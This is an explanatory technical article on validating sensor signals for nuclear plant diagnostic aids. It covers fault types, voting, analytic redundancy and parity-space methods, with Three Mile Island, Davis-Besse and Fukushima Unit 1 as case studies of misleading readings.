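# Sensor signal validation for nuclear plant diagnostic aids

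## How a plant reading reaches a diagnostic aid, and how it goes wrong

Signal validation means testing instrument readings before people or computers act on them. In a nuclear power plant, these readings are mostly temperatures, pressures, flows, water levels and neutron flux. Operators, automatic control and protection systems, and diagnostic aids all use them. Diagnostic aids are computer systems that show operators what state the plant is in or what has failed. Engineers built many of them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If an aid receives a wrong pressure reading, even a sound diagnostic rule produces a wrong diagnosis, and nothing on the screen marks it as doubtful.

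Holbert and Upadhyaya (1990), in *An Integrated Signal Validation System for Nuclear Power Plants*, define signal validation as the detection, isolation and characterization of faulty signals. Many designs also replace the bad reading with a better estimate. Operators have always compared gauges by eye, but no crew can cross-check all the instrument channels in a large plant by hand. *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system*, a report by Combustion Engineering and the University of Tennessee, puts the number of channels at several hundred.

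### Two kinds of plant

American power reactors come in two types. In a pressurized water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid. The hot water runs inside the tubes of a steam generator. Feedwater from a separate circuit surrounds the tubes, boils, and leaves as steam for the turbine. A condenser turns the steam back into water, and pumps return it to the steam generator.

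The core's own circuit also includes the pressurizer, a tank with water in the lower part and steam above. *Reactor Concepts Manual Pressurized Water Reactor Systems*, a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that coolant expands as it warms, rises into the pressurizer and compresses the steam, so level and pressure rise together. A spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam and lowers the pressure. If that fails, relief valves open and release steam into a relief tank, with safety valves as a backup. The level gauge therefore responds to the coolant's temperature as well as its quantity, so a high level is poor proof that the core has enough water.

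In a boiling water reactor, water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. If the isolation valves on the steam lines close, the vessel loses its normal outlet for heat while the fuel continues to produce some. Safety relief valves upstream of the isolation valves then open and pass the steam into the suppression pool, a large body of water that condenses it. Instruments therefore show steam flow to the turbine stopping, vessel pressure rising, relief valves opening and the pool warming, so an engineer can check any one of these readings against the others.

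The designers of the relief system assumed that an indication might fail. According to the NRC's *Item B-55 Improved Reliability Target Rock Safety Relief Valves*, they sized the system for a closure of the isolation valves in which the position switches fail to shut the reactor down. An instrument's location also limits what it can measure. Peach Bottom's safety analysis report, *PBAPS UFSAR* (2007), places the flow restrictors in the steam lines downstream of the relief valves, so a flow measurement taken there would miss any steam that left through a relief valve.

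### One reading, from pipe to screen

Ray, Geiger and colleagues tested a validation program on a 5-megawatt research reactor at MIT (*Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, 1983). The reactor's coolant flow, normally 143 kilograms per second, is a convenient reading to follow.

The water loses pressure as it passes through an orifice, a narrowing in the pipe. Thin tubes called sensing lines typically carry the pressure from each side of the orifice to the sensor. A blocked line can slow or stop the sensor's response to pressure changes. Hashemian, who works on testing nuclear instruments, treats checks for blockage and response time as separate from calibration. A transmitter turns the pressure difference into an electrical signal, and its zero point or sensitivity can shift as the transmitter ages.

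The transmitter and its amplifiers need power, and when the supply fails, the signal often falls to zero volts. On a scale from 0 to 10 volts, this looks like no flow, but on a scale from −10 to +10 volts, it is the middle of the range and can look like an ordinary reading. One supply may also feed many instruments, so a single failure can affect many readings.

Filters and amplifiers condition the signal next, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. Some noise always gets through. *System for determining DC drift and noise level using parity-space validation*, Nasrallah and Graham's patent for the Electric Power Research Institute, notes that part of this noise comes from the process, since boiling in a steam generator makes the level reading fluctuate even when the instrument is perfect. *On-line testing of calibration of process instrumentation channels in nuclear power plants*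 locates calibration drift, a slow error, in both the field sensors and the equipment that converts and conditions their signals, so replacing a sensor does not always fix it.

The computer then applies a formula to get kilograms per second. This formula is the measurement model, the assumed link between the true state of the plant and what a sensor shows. Flow varies with the square root of the pressure difference, but Ray and colleagues saved computing time by using a straight-line approximation around the normal point. This was safe because the MIT reactor ran at constant flow. If the flow had dropped to half, the pressure difference would have dropped to a quarter, and the approximation would have given 62.5% of normal flow. The screen would have shown about 89 kilograms per second when the actual flow was 71.5, even with every component working properly.

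The display is the last step. If the data link stops and the screen keeps showing the last value it received, the operator sees an out-of-date reading.

### The faults

In the examples below, the true flow is 143 kilograms per second and the meter reads from 0 to 200. The faulty values are invented.

| Fault | What the reading does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stays wrong by a constant amount | A steady 149 |
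| Drift | Moves slowly away from the truth | 143 in January, 144 in February, 145 in March |
| Failure to full scale or zero | Jumps to an end of the range | 200, or 0 |
| Sticking | Stops responding at the sensor | Flow falls to 120; the sensor's output stays at 143 |
| Noise | Scatters around the true value | 137, 150, 140, 145 |
| Stale data | Stops updating in the computer or display | Flow falls to 120 and the sensor follows; the screen holds 143 |
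| Common-cause fault | Goes wrong on several instruments at once | A technician calibrates four meters against one bad reference; all four read 150 |

Noise and drift need different treatment, and averaging over time can separate them. Nasrallah and Graham keep a running average of the disagreement among like sensors over roughly the last 50 to 100 samples, which cancels the noise and leaves the drift. Sticking and stale data are harder to detect because they cause no symptoms while the plant is steady. For example, a flow meter stuck at 143 reads correctly as long as the flow stays at 143.

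In two further cases, a reading can mislead even though no hardware in the instrument has failed. A valve's indicator lamp may take its signal from the control circuit instead of the valve. The lamp then goes out when the controller orders the valve shut, even if the valve has jammed open, and the operator mistakes the command for the valve's position. The operators at Three Mile Island had a lamp of this kind.

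The other case is a sensor whose measuring principle no longer holds. The neutron detectors around the MIT core measured flux at particular spots, and the computer scaled each reading up to total power. This works as long as the pattern of flux around the core doesn't change. Because the control blades disturb that pattern, Ray and colleagues made each scale factor depend on blade position. But opening a port that experimenters use to draw out radiation also changed one detector's scale factor, enough to set off a fault alarm even though the detector was working.

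### Range checks, pairs and votes

A range check rejects values outside set limits. With limits slightly inside the ends of the scale, it rejects the 200 and the 0 in the table and accepts everything else. Tighter limits would reject more faulty readings, but in an accident the true value may leave its usual range, and the check would then discard a correct reading when operators need it.

Comparing two sensors does better. The MIT reactor had two measurements of the temperature difference between the hot and cold coolant pipes, which at full power averaged 7.81 and 7.73 °C. Ray and colleagues gave each sensor an error bound, the largest error they expected from it in good health, and counted two readings *m*₁ and *m*₂ as consistent when

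|*m*₁ − *m*₂| ≤ *b*₁ + *b*₂

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the bounds. They chose bounds between 0.3 and 0.5 °C. At 0.4 °C each, the sensors may differ by 0.8 °C. If one reads 9.0 and the other 7.7, something is wrong, but the pair gives no hint which, and averaging them to 8.35 just spreads the error. Passing the test guarantees less than it seems to, as well. If a healthy sensor happens to read 0.4 °C high, its partner can read 1.2 °C high and still pass, an error of about 15%.

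A third sensor allows a vote, most simply by taking the median. The three MIT flux detectors averaged 4.806, 4.842 and 4.814 megawatts at full load, with a median of 4.814. If the highest drops to zero, the median moves only to 4.806. Ray and colleagues instead test all three pairs for agreement. When one sensor is bad, only the pair without it agrees. This test cannot always identify the bad sensor. With bounds of 0.1 megawatts on each reading, for example, readings of 4.70, 4.85 and 5.00 show that there is a fault, because the highest and lowest disagree, but the middle reading agrees with both, so there is no majority to locate the fault.

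Detection, isolation and replacement are therefore separate tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation identifies the faulty sensor or component, and replacement supplies a usable value. In the open-port case, the program detected a disagreement, isolated the detector, and estimated power from the remaining sensors. This was useful, but an operator had to work out that the cause was an open port, which someone might have opened by mistake.

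Voting fails against a common-cause fault. If two of three detectors lose the same power supply and both read zero, the median is zero. In the pairwise test, the two dead detectors agree, so the good one is isolated as faulty.

### Calculating a reading from other quantities

The methods described so far rely on direct redundancy, in which several sensors measure the same quantity. Analytic redundancy uses a physical relation to calculate the quantity from sensors that measure other things. Ray and colleagues wanted it because commercial plants often lack three sensors for ordinary variables such as feedwater flow and steam flow, and cost, limited space and radiation make it hard to add more.

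The relation used at MIT was conservation of energy, by which the coolant's temperature rise equals the reactor's power divided by the coolant flow and by the heat capacity of water. With 4.8 megawatts, 143 kilograms per second and 4,175 joules per kilogram per degree, the rise is about 8.0 °C. That is some 0.3 °C above the sensor readings, a difference as large as the tightest error bound. The full model also accounted for heat escaping into the reflector and shield around the core, and for the time water takes to travel between the core and the heat exchanger. Its estimate averaged 7.735 °C, close enough to the readings to serve as a third sensor.

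The most telling of their tests fed the same slow drift into both temperature-difference sensors while the reactor ran. The two sensors still agreed, so the program wrongly isolated the calculated value as the faulty one. But the screen did show a disagreement, which a comparison of the two sensors alone would have missed. Someone then had to inspect the other readings to decide whether both sensors had failed alike, the plant itself had changed, or one of the model's inputs was wrong. Two decades later, the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* makes the same distinction between methods that only compare like sensors, which cannot detect such shared failures during operation, and models built on other, related quantities, which can.

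### Two ways to be wrong

Every validator can accept a bad reading or reject a good one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. False rejection is easy to underrate because most instruments work. The NRC review cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the channels that plants calibrated needed correction. If five of 100 channels are bad, a validator that catches all five but also rejects 5% of the healthy ones raises nearly ten alarms. About half of those are false, and operators quickly learn to ignore alarms that are wrong that often.

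Designers have several ways to balance false alarms against missed failures. Nasrallah and Graham declare a sensor failed only after, for example, three inconsistent samples in a row. This filters out momentary noise but delays the response to a real failure. Designers can also use more than two ratings. The NRC review describes a middle band, between acceptable and inoperable, for instruments that should be listed for calibration.

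The MIT program raised almost no false alarms over several months, and when a flow sensor actually failed, the program isolated it immediately. But that failure was abrupt and large, which is the easiest kind to detect, and the researchers made their simulated sensor failures large enough to exceed the error bounds. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the program detects smaller errors.

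Ray and colleagues also let an error bound change with conditions. One of their power sensors measured gamma rays from the coolant in the outlet pipe, so it lagged behind the neutron detectors whenever power changed. They widened its bound during those changes to prevent false alarms. While the bound was wide, a larger fault in that sensor could also go undetected, and a change in power is one of the times when a diagnostic aid is needed.

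## Three Mile Island, 1979: working instruments and a wrong diagnosis

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania, began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the supply of feedwater to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators cut back the emergency water supply because they believed the system was too full. About half the core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny and an NRC inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin both reported that several control room readings pointed to the leak while the crew still believed the valve was shut.

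The times and readings below come from the preliminary chronology in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to plant owners eight days after the accident. The hot leg is the pipe that carries water from the core to a steam generator. Pressures are in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Time from start | Readings and actions |
|---|---|
| 3–6 seconds | Pressure reaches 2,255 psi and the relief valve opens |
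| 9–12 seconds | The reactor shuts down on high pressure |
| 12–15 seconds | Pressure falls to 2,205 psi; the relief valve should have closed |
| 1 minute | Pressurizer level begins to rise |
| 2 minutes | Pressure is down to 1,600 psi; emergency injection starts automatically |
| 4–11 minutes | Level is off the top of the scale; operators stop one injection pump at about 4½ minutes and another at about 10½ |
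| 6 minutes | Pressure bottoms out at 1,350 psi with the hot leg at 584°F (307°C); the coolant boils |
| 15 minutes | A rupture disk on the relief tank bursts |
| 20–60 minutes | Pressure settles near 1,015 psi and temperature near 550°F |
| 1¼–1⅔ hours | Operators stop the main coolant pumps |
| 1¾–2 hours | Hot-leg temperature starts to climb and goes off scale at 620°F |
| 2.3 hours | Operators close a block valve, which stops the leak |

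The crew also faced steam generators that were drying out because closed valves blocked the backup feedwater for the first eight minutes.

### The lamp

The relief valve opened when current reached its solenoid and should have closed when the current stopped. The lamp on the control panel showed only whether the current was on. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had added the lamp after a 1978 incident in which the valve opened and the crew had no indication of it. On the morning of the accident, pressure fell, the controller cut the current, the lamp went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

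The valve's indicator lamp worked as designed, so a validator looking for a broken instrument would have found none. Voting would not have helped either, because three lamps on one circuit go out together. A switch on the valve itself would have helped, but only by measuring the valve's position, which the lamp circuit did not measure.

Other instruments contradicted the lamp almost at once. Reactor pressure kept falling after the valve should have closed, dropping another 600 psi within two minutes. At seven and a half minutes a sump pump started in the reactor building, a sign that water was collecting on the floor. Steam still entering the relief tank raised the pressure there to 190 psi, and the tank's disk burst. But the tank's gauges were on a panel behind the main console, where the operators couldn't see them.

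### The hot pipe

A sensor measured the temperature of the pipe between the valve and the tank, and a high reading should have been good evidence that the valve was open. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. Operators told the Kemeny commission that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking slightly, and that they were used to readings near 200°F. During the accident, the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). The shift supervisor remembered readings around 230°F and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening at the start.

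The sensor was working, and a second or third one on the same pipe would have read the same. But the leak had raised the usual reading so far that an alarming one no longer stood out. The way steam behaves when it escapes narrowed the gap further. Its pressure drops sharply as it passes through a small opening, and its temperature settles close to the boiling point at the lower pressure, which is 212°F at atmospheric pressure and 285°F at roughly 39 psi above it. So even a wide-open valve leaves the pipe far cooler than the pressurizer, and only tens of degrees hotter than a slight leak does.

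How long the pipe stayed hot was better evidence of steam flow than its temperature at any one moment. Leftover heat fades, so a pipe still at 280°F an hour later must be receiving steam. An aid that stored the temperature history could have shown this, but a single reading could not.

### What a dark lamp is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the diagnosis depends on what the lamp measures. Suppose a diagnostic aid starts with a 2% probability that the valve is stuck open, which gives odds of about 0.0204 (0.02/0.98). The lamp is dark, which the operators read as "closed".

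If the aid treats the lamp as a position sensor that is wrong 1% of the time, a dark lamp has a probability of 0.01 with the valve open and 0.99 with it closed. The aid multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

0.0204 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0002, a chance of about 0.02%

If the aid instead treats the lamp as a command signal, the chance stays at 2%. The lamp goes dark whenever the controller cuts the current, whether or not the valve closes, so a dark lamp is equally likely in both cases.

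Now the aid learns that the discharge pipe is hot, and suppose this is 20 times likelier with an open valve than with a closed one. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives:

- lamp as position sensor: 0.0041, a chance of about 0.4%
- lamp as command signal: 0.41, a chance of about 29%

Both versions use the same readings and arithmetic, but one gives a probability of 0.4% and the other gives 29%. An operator would probably ignore the first figure but check the block valve on seeing the second. The misplaced confidence in the lower figure comes entirely from the measurement model.

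If the lamp is taken as a position sensor, it counts 99 to 1 against an open valve, and one clue that favors an open valve 20 to 1 cannot cancel that. A second clue of the same strength, such as high pressure in the relief tank, would raise the two figures to 7.6% and 89%. Even these figures are too high, because the calculation treats the clues as independent. The valve really had opened for a few seconds at the start, and that alone would warm the pipe and raise the tank pressure, even if the valve had then closed properly.

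Even without knowing how every lamp in the plant is wired, the designer of an aid can limit the damage by building in a small doubt about each lamp, so that later evidence still counts. If the aid allows a 5% chance that the lamp shows only the command sent to the valve, the dark lamp counts about 17 to 1 against an open valve instead of 99 to 1. The hot pipe then raises the chance of an open valve to 2.4%, and a second clue that also multiplies the odds by 20 raises it to 33%.

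The pipe sensor also needs a measurement model. The factor of 20 assumes that the pipe is normally cool when the valve is closed. If the valve is known to leak, a hot pipe might be only twice as likely when the valve is stuck open as when it is closed, and the reading would raise the probability of a stuck-open valve from 2% to just 3.9%. On those numbers, the crew's dismissal of the reading looks much less foolish. The sensor had lost most of its diagnostic value because the plant kept operating with the leak.

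### A correct level and a wrong inference

The operators cut back the injection because of the pressurizer level. In normal operation, the pressurizer is the only part of the reactor's primary circuit that contains steam. The rest is full of water, so the pressurizer level, corrected for temperature, shows how much water the whole circuit holds.

The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, in the steam. As steam escaped, pressure dropped throughout the circuit until the hot water elsewhere began to boil. The new steam took up more space than the water it came from, and it pushed water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer level went off the top of the scale while the circuit as a whole was losing water.

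Some people suspected at first that the level instrument had failed, but it probably showed the level in the pressurizer correctly. The NRC bulletin describes the mistake as one of reasoning, referring to "erroneous inferences of high level" in the coolant system. Several gauges on the pressurizer would all have shown it nearly full, so a vote among them would have made the crew more certain of the wrong conclusion.

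Comparing two ordinary readings, hot-leg temperature and coolant pressure, with a table of boiling points would have exposed the problem. Fifteen seconds into the accident, the hot leg was at 611°F and the pressure was still about 450 psi above the pressure at which water boils at that temperature. At six minutes, the hot leg was at 584°F and the pressure was 1,350 psi, almost exactly the boiling pressure for that temperature. From 20 minutes to an hour, the coolant was still at its boiling point, at about 550°F and 1,015 psi. Once there is steam outside the pressurizer, the pressurizer level no longer indicates how much water is in the circuit. The main coolant pumps were also vibrating, a further sign that steam was mixed with the water, and the operators switched them off to protect them.

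Comparing pressure with temperature in this way is a simple form of analytic redundancy. But a validator with the wrong model could have rejected a working gauge on the same data. Suppose its model assumes that the circuit is full of liquid. Water contracts as it cools, so when the hot leg falls from 611°F to 584°F while water leaks out, the model predicts a falling level. The gauge shows a rising one, so the residual grows and the validator isolates the gauge as faulty, which is a false rejection. This might have helped the crew by luck, because they would have stopped relying on the level, but they would have looked for a broken gauge when the real problem was boiling coolant.

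### Core temperatures that nobody believed

Fifty-two thermocouples measured the temperature of the water leaving the core at different points. A thermocouple joins two metal alloys, and its voltage depends on temperature. The plant computer printed question marks in place of readings above 700°F. Between four and five hours into the accident, technicians measured the voltages directly. Some corresponded to about 200°F and others to more than 2,000°F (1,100°C). The people in charge took the spread as a sign that the thermocouples were unreliable and disregarded the high readings.

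Some of the thermocouples were probably damaged. A few produced about 75 millivolts, far above anything in the published tables for their alloys, so those readings could not have been true temperatures. Engineers later disagreed about whether damage would make a thermocouple read low or high. Some expected it to read low, which would make the high readings more alarming. Others pointed to kinds of damage, already seen in a research reactor at Oak Ridge, that produce falsely high voltages. But doubts about a few thermocouples did not justify dismissing all the high readings, and the core had been severely overheated.

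The computer's question marks clearly illustrate the weakness of a range check. A limit of 700°F is sensible while water covers the core, because a higher reading then almost certainly means a bad sensor, but the same limit removes the most important readings when the core is boiling dry. The computer could have shown "above 700°F", which would have kept the warning even if the exact figure was doubtful. Similarly, the off-scale hot-leg reading of 620°F looked like the full-scale sensor failure that a range check is meant to catch, but it also meant that the temperature was at least 620°F.

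Voting would have made matters worse. It works only when sensors measure the same quantity, and these thermocouples were above different parts of the core. When only some of the fuel is under water, large differences between their readings are real. Taking the median would have hidden the hottest spots.

Comparing the thermocouples with other instruments was a better check, and it supported the high readings. At the hot-leg temperature of 620°F, water stays liquid only above roughly 1,770 psi. The pressure had been far lower, so the hot leg must have contained superheated steam, which could form only by passing over dry fuel. Radiation alarms had also gone off. Dismissing the thermocouple readings meant assuming that many separately wired sensors had failed high, and that the hot-leg temperature readings and radiation monitors were wrong for some other reason.

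By this time the core had been overheating for at least two hours, so believing the readings could not have prevented the first damage, but it might have changed what came next. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the relief valve was open again three hours into the accident, the operators opened it at seven and a half hours to lower the pressure, and they did not restart a main coolant pump until hour 16.

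### Were the indications faulty?

The lamp, the pipe sensor and the level gauge all worked during the accident. Some thermocouples were probably damaged, but the crew's mistake was to trust their readings too little. The accident is often blamed on faulty indications, which is mostly wrong if "faulty" means broken but fair if it includes bad design, because the lamp showed the command sent to the valve when the crew needed to know the valve's position. The difference matters when designing a remedy. An engineer who thinks the sensors failed will install more of the same kind, and in this accident the added sensors would have agreed with the existing ones.

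The operators had also learned to respond to a high pressurizer level by cutting back injection. Almost the same event had occurred on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant also built by Babcock & Wilcox. Feedwater stopped, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the crew shut off the injection. After about 20 minutes they understood what was happening and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only about 9% power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown than the fuel at Three Mile Island, and the core was unharmed.

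In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, argues that both crews did what their training required. Operators learned never to let the injection pumps fill the pressurizer completely, because a circuit with no steam cushion can reach damaging pressures. An operator who broke this rule in the manufacturer's simulator failed the certification exam. Derivan accepts that the rule was right for a leak from the water-filled part of the circuit, which makes level and pressure fall together. But when steam leaks from the top of the pressurizer, the level rises and the rule is dangerous. He says nobody at the manufacturer had worked this out.

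His best evidence is an exchange of memos inside Babcock & Wilcox in November 1977. An engineer named Kelly wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the injection when the level began to recover, without regard to pressure. He suggested new guidance but did not explain that boiling had driven the level up. Nine days later a colleague named Walters replied that the operators had responded correctly for people with their training. Walters stated his assumption that pressure and level move in the same direction when coolant is leaking. This measurement model was wrong for the leak that had prompted the memo.

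Derivan acknowledges that he has a stake in the argument, since he was in charge when his own crew made the same move. He also suspects that the official investigators avoided blaming the manufacturer because a lawsuit was coming, but he infers this and cites no document. His central point doesn't depend on that suspicion. Five licensed operators at Davis-Besse agreed to stop the injection, and a different crew did the same 18 months later, which is hard to explain as individual carelessness. The Kemeny commission called the operators' actions the major factor in the accident, but it attributed those actions partly to poor training, unclear procedures and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

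In Derivan's account, his crew hesitated to restart the injection even after they understood why the level was off scale, because the rule they had learned was tied to the indicated level. A diagnostic aid that only marked the reading as misleading might not have been enough, since the crew also needed a different quantity to act on.

### What the regulator told plants to do

On 5 April, days after the accident, the NRC instructed owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants that operators should not rely on pressurizer level alone and should also examine pressure and other signs of how much water the reactor coolant system held. It also required the owners to review any events at their own plants that resembled the one at Davis-Besse.

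The new rule for stopping injection went further. Once low pressure had started the high-pressure pumps, operators had to keep them running until either the separate low-pressure pumps had delivered a steady flow for 20 minutes, or the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes and every hot-leg and cold-leg temperature was at least 50°F below the boiling point at the existing pressure. If operators later lost that margin, they had to restart injection.

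At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped the first injection pump about two and a half minutes after injection began, and the margin to boiling at six minutes was zero. Later in the first hour, pressure was near 1,015 psi and the boiling point was about 548°F. Under this rule, the hot leg would have had to be more than 50°F cooler than that, below 498°F, before the operators could stop injection. It was at about 550°F. The rule also meant that a high pressurizer level was no longer a reason to stop injection.

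On 14 April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) told owners of Westinghouse plants that operators were not to base decisions on a single indication when others could confirm it. Each plant had to list the readings that would reveal an open relief valve, such as the temperature of the discharge pipe, the position indication, and the temperature or pressure of the relief tank. If the valve stuck open, operators had to close the block valve by hand. The bulletin did not require the position indication to come from the valve itself, so a plant could have listed a command lamp like the one at Three Mile Island. The NRC later required both a direct indication of whether relief valves were open and computer displays of the main safety variables.

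The same bulletin corrected an automatic system that relied on the same mistaken idea as the operators. Some Westinghouse plants started emergency injection only when pressurizer pressure and pressurizer level were both low. Requiring two signals guards against a false start, but in a leak like the one at Three Mile Island the level rises, so the second signal may never arrive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had owners set the level channels permanently to "low" so that low pressure alone would start the pumps. Although operators were told never to trust one reading, the pumps could start on one signal because an unnecessary start is usually a nuisance, while a failure to start can destroy the core.

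### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

In 2011 a water level gauge failed in a more basic way at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, a boiling water reactor in Japan, because the accident removed the reference it measured against. The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the vessel with that of a reference leg, a separate column of water that condensing steam normally keeps full. The lower the water in the vessel, the larger the difference. As the core overheated, heat boiled water out of the reference leg, so the difference shrank and the gauge read too high, by roughly one meter for each meter of water lost from the column. At about 9:20 p.m. on 11 March it showed water 20 centimeters above the top of the fuel, although later analyses found that the core had been uncovered since early evening. When workers recalibrated the gauge in May, they found the level more than five meters below the top of the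 fuel. The Japanese government's investigation committee traced the false readings to the loss of water from the reference leg. A second gauge of the same type has its own reference leg inside the same hot containment, so both gauges can drift upward together and still agree.

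## The 1981 steam-generator study: parity space and analytic redundancy

At Three Mile Island, anyone who compared the coolant's pressure and temperature with a table of boiling points could have seen that the coolant was boiling. By 1981 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities, and the US Department of Energy were studying computers that would make such comparisons continuously. In *Sensor Validation*, Deyst, Kanazawa and Pasquenza (1981) describe the plan for a single database of validated readings and for programs that would use it to monitor core cooling, detect disturbances and confirm that equipment had responded to its controls. They considered validation a prerequisite because a system that sometimes gave operators wrong information would quickly lose its value.

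The reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering worked for EPRI with the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which specialized in guidance systems for aircraft and spacecraft. Meijer, Pasquenza and colleagues (1981), in *On-Line Power Plant Signal Validation Technique Utilizing Parity-Space Representation and Analytic Redundancy*, designed a validation program for the steam generator and feedwater system of a pressurized water reactor. This part of the plant matters commercially as well as for safety. Three decades later, Thomas, Whaley and Federico (2012), in *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control*, still ranked feedwater and turbine control as the leading causes of unplanned outages.

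### What the engineers tested

Meijer and colleagues tested their program on a computer simulation of the steam generator and its feedwater supply. They inserted various sensor failures, both while the simulated plant ran steadily and while its conditions were changing, and the program isolated the faulty sensors correctly. In *A Signal Validation Methodology for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), Deckert, Fisher and colleagues added realistic noise to the simulated signals, and the method again isolated the inserted faults. They also claimed that the method had an "inherent capability" to isolate common-cause faults and failures of plant equipment, and repeated this claim in the journal version, *Signal validation for nuclear power plants* (1983).

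These were all simulations. A simulated steam generator follows its programmers' equations exactly, so testing a validator on one exposes it only to the model errors that somebody thought to include. Live tests on the MIT reactor came soon afterwards, but that reactor heats water to only about 50 °C and has no steam generator, so the tests did not include boiling, the hardest part of the problem to model.

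### Cancelling the true value

The mathematics came from aviation, where, as Nasrallah and Graham recount, Potter and Suman developed the parity-space method in 1977 for "arrays of skewed instruments" in flight control systems. An aircraft's rotation has three components, and designers can mount gyroscopes at an angle so that each one senses a different mixture of the three. Comparing these gyroscopes in pairs doesn't reveal a failure, because their readings should differ anyway. But four gyroscopes give four readings of three unknowns, so there is one combination of the readings in which the rotation cancels out. If that combination is far from zero, a gyroscope has failed.

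A nuclear plant usually needs a simpler version, with several sensors measuring one quantity. The readings obey

m = Hx + e

where m is the list of readings, x is the true value, e is the list of errors, and H says how strongly each sensor responds to x. For three sensors that all measure x directly, H is a column of three ones, and the equation just says that each reading equals the true value plus an error.

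The method looks for combinations of readings from which x disappears. The difference *m*₂ − *m*₃ is one, because it equals *e*₂ − *e*₃ whatever the true value is. Any combination works if its coefficients add up to zero. Three readings of one unknown allow two independent combinations of this kind, and the matrix V holds their coefficients, one combination per row:

- row 1: 0.816, −0.408, −0.408
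- row 2: 0, 0.707, −0.707

V has to meet two conditions. VH = 0 means that the coefficients in each row add up to zero, so the true value cancels. VV′ = I, where V′ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, means that each row has length one and that the rows are at right angles, so neither combination repeats information from the other. The parity vector is then

p = Vm = V(Hx + e) = (VH)x + Ve = Ve

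The engineer calculates p from the readings, yet its value depends only on the errors.

With three sensors, p consists of two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, called the parity space. An error in one sensor moves the arrow in the direction given by that sensor's column of V. The three directions lie 120 degrees apart, and an error of 1 unit moves the arrow 0.816 units. The arrow stays short while all the sensors are healthy. If one fails high, the arrow grows in that sensor's direction, or in the opposite direction if the sensor fails low.

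### Three readings worked through

Suppose three sensors read 100, 101 and 110, each with an error bound of 2. Multiplying the readings by V gives the parity vector p = (−4.49, −6.36), which has length 7.79. To find the faulty sensor, the engineer splits p, for each sensor, into components parallel and perpendicular to that sensor's axis.

| Sensor | Reading | Part along its axis | Part across its axis |
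|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −4.49 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 101 | −3.27 | 7.07 |
| 3 | 110 | 7.76 | 0.71 |

The parity vector lies almost entirely along sensor 3's axis. Its component perpendicular to that axis is 0.71, which is the difference between the other two readings divided by √2. Two healthy sensors may differ by as much as 4, the sum of their error bounds, so the limit for this component is 4/√2, or 2.83. The perpendicular component is within the limit only for sensor 3's axis, which means that the other two sensors agree. The program therefore rejects sensor 3 and averages the other two readings to get 100.5.

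For like sensors, this geometry gives the same result as comparing every pair. Ray and colleagues at MIT compared pairs because this needs no multiplication. Their whole program fitted in about 20 kilobytes of memory and finished a cycle in under 130 milliseconds. Four sensors form six pairs. The program can grade each sensor by how many others it agrees with, and it takes its estimate from the largest group that agrees. If no pair agrees, as with readings of 100, 110 and 120 in this example, at least two sensors have failed and the program may have no estimate.

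The vector form is useful because it also covers cases where no two readings can be compared directly, such as the slanted gyroscopes. Northeast Utilities built it into the safety displays of two reactors, according to the *User's guide for signal validation software*. A technical document from Westinghouse (2025) still lists a parity-space average alongside three simpler averaging methods.

### Errors that cancel along with the true value

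If a shared error adds 10 to every reading, the sensors show 110, 111 and 120. The new parity vector is V(m + 10H), which equals Vm + 10VH. Since VH is zero, p doesn't change. The program again rejects sensor 3 and reports 110.5, with no indication of the shared error. A different V or a tighter limit would not help, because any V that removes the true value also removes an error common to all the sensors.

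The program detects an error shared by only two of the three sensors but attributes it to the third. The three columns of V add up to zero, so if sensors 1 and 2 both read 10 too high, the arrow is the same as when sensor 3 reads 10 too low. A single fault is the more likely explanation if sensors fail independently, but a power failure at the Crystal River 3 plant in Florida had violated that assumption in 1980.

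### A calculated value as an extra sensor

To catch a shared error, the program needs a value from another source. When the water level in a steam generator is steady, feedwater must be entering as fast as water leaves as steam and blowdown, a small stream that operators drain to remove impurities. If the steam flow is 500 kilograms per second and the blowdown is 5, the feedwater flow should be 505. The program can treat this figure as the reading of an extra feedwater meter.

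The calculated value needs its own error bound, which is usually wider than a real meter's because errors in the inputs carry over. In this invented example, the steam flow meter contributes 8 kilograms per second, the blowdown measurement 1, and imperfections in the balance 3, for a total of 12, compared with 8 for each of the two real feedwater meters.

If the real meters read 506 and 530, their difference of 24 exceeds the 16 that their bounds allow, so one of them is wrong. The calculated value, 505, is close to 506 but differs from 530 by 25, more than the 20 allowed for that pair, so the program rejects the meter reading 530.

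If deposits build up in both feedwater meters and both read 530, they outvote the calculated value, as the two drifting temperature sensors did at MIT. The disagreement of 25 kilograms per second has several possible explanations, each calling for a different response. The feedwater meters may both read high, the steam flow meter may read low, or all the meters may be right and that much water may be leaking from the pipe between the feedwater meters and the steam generator.

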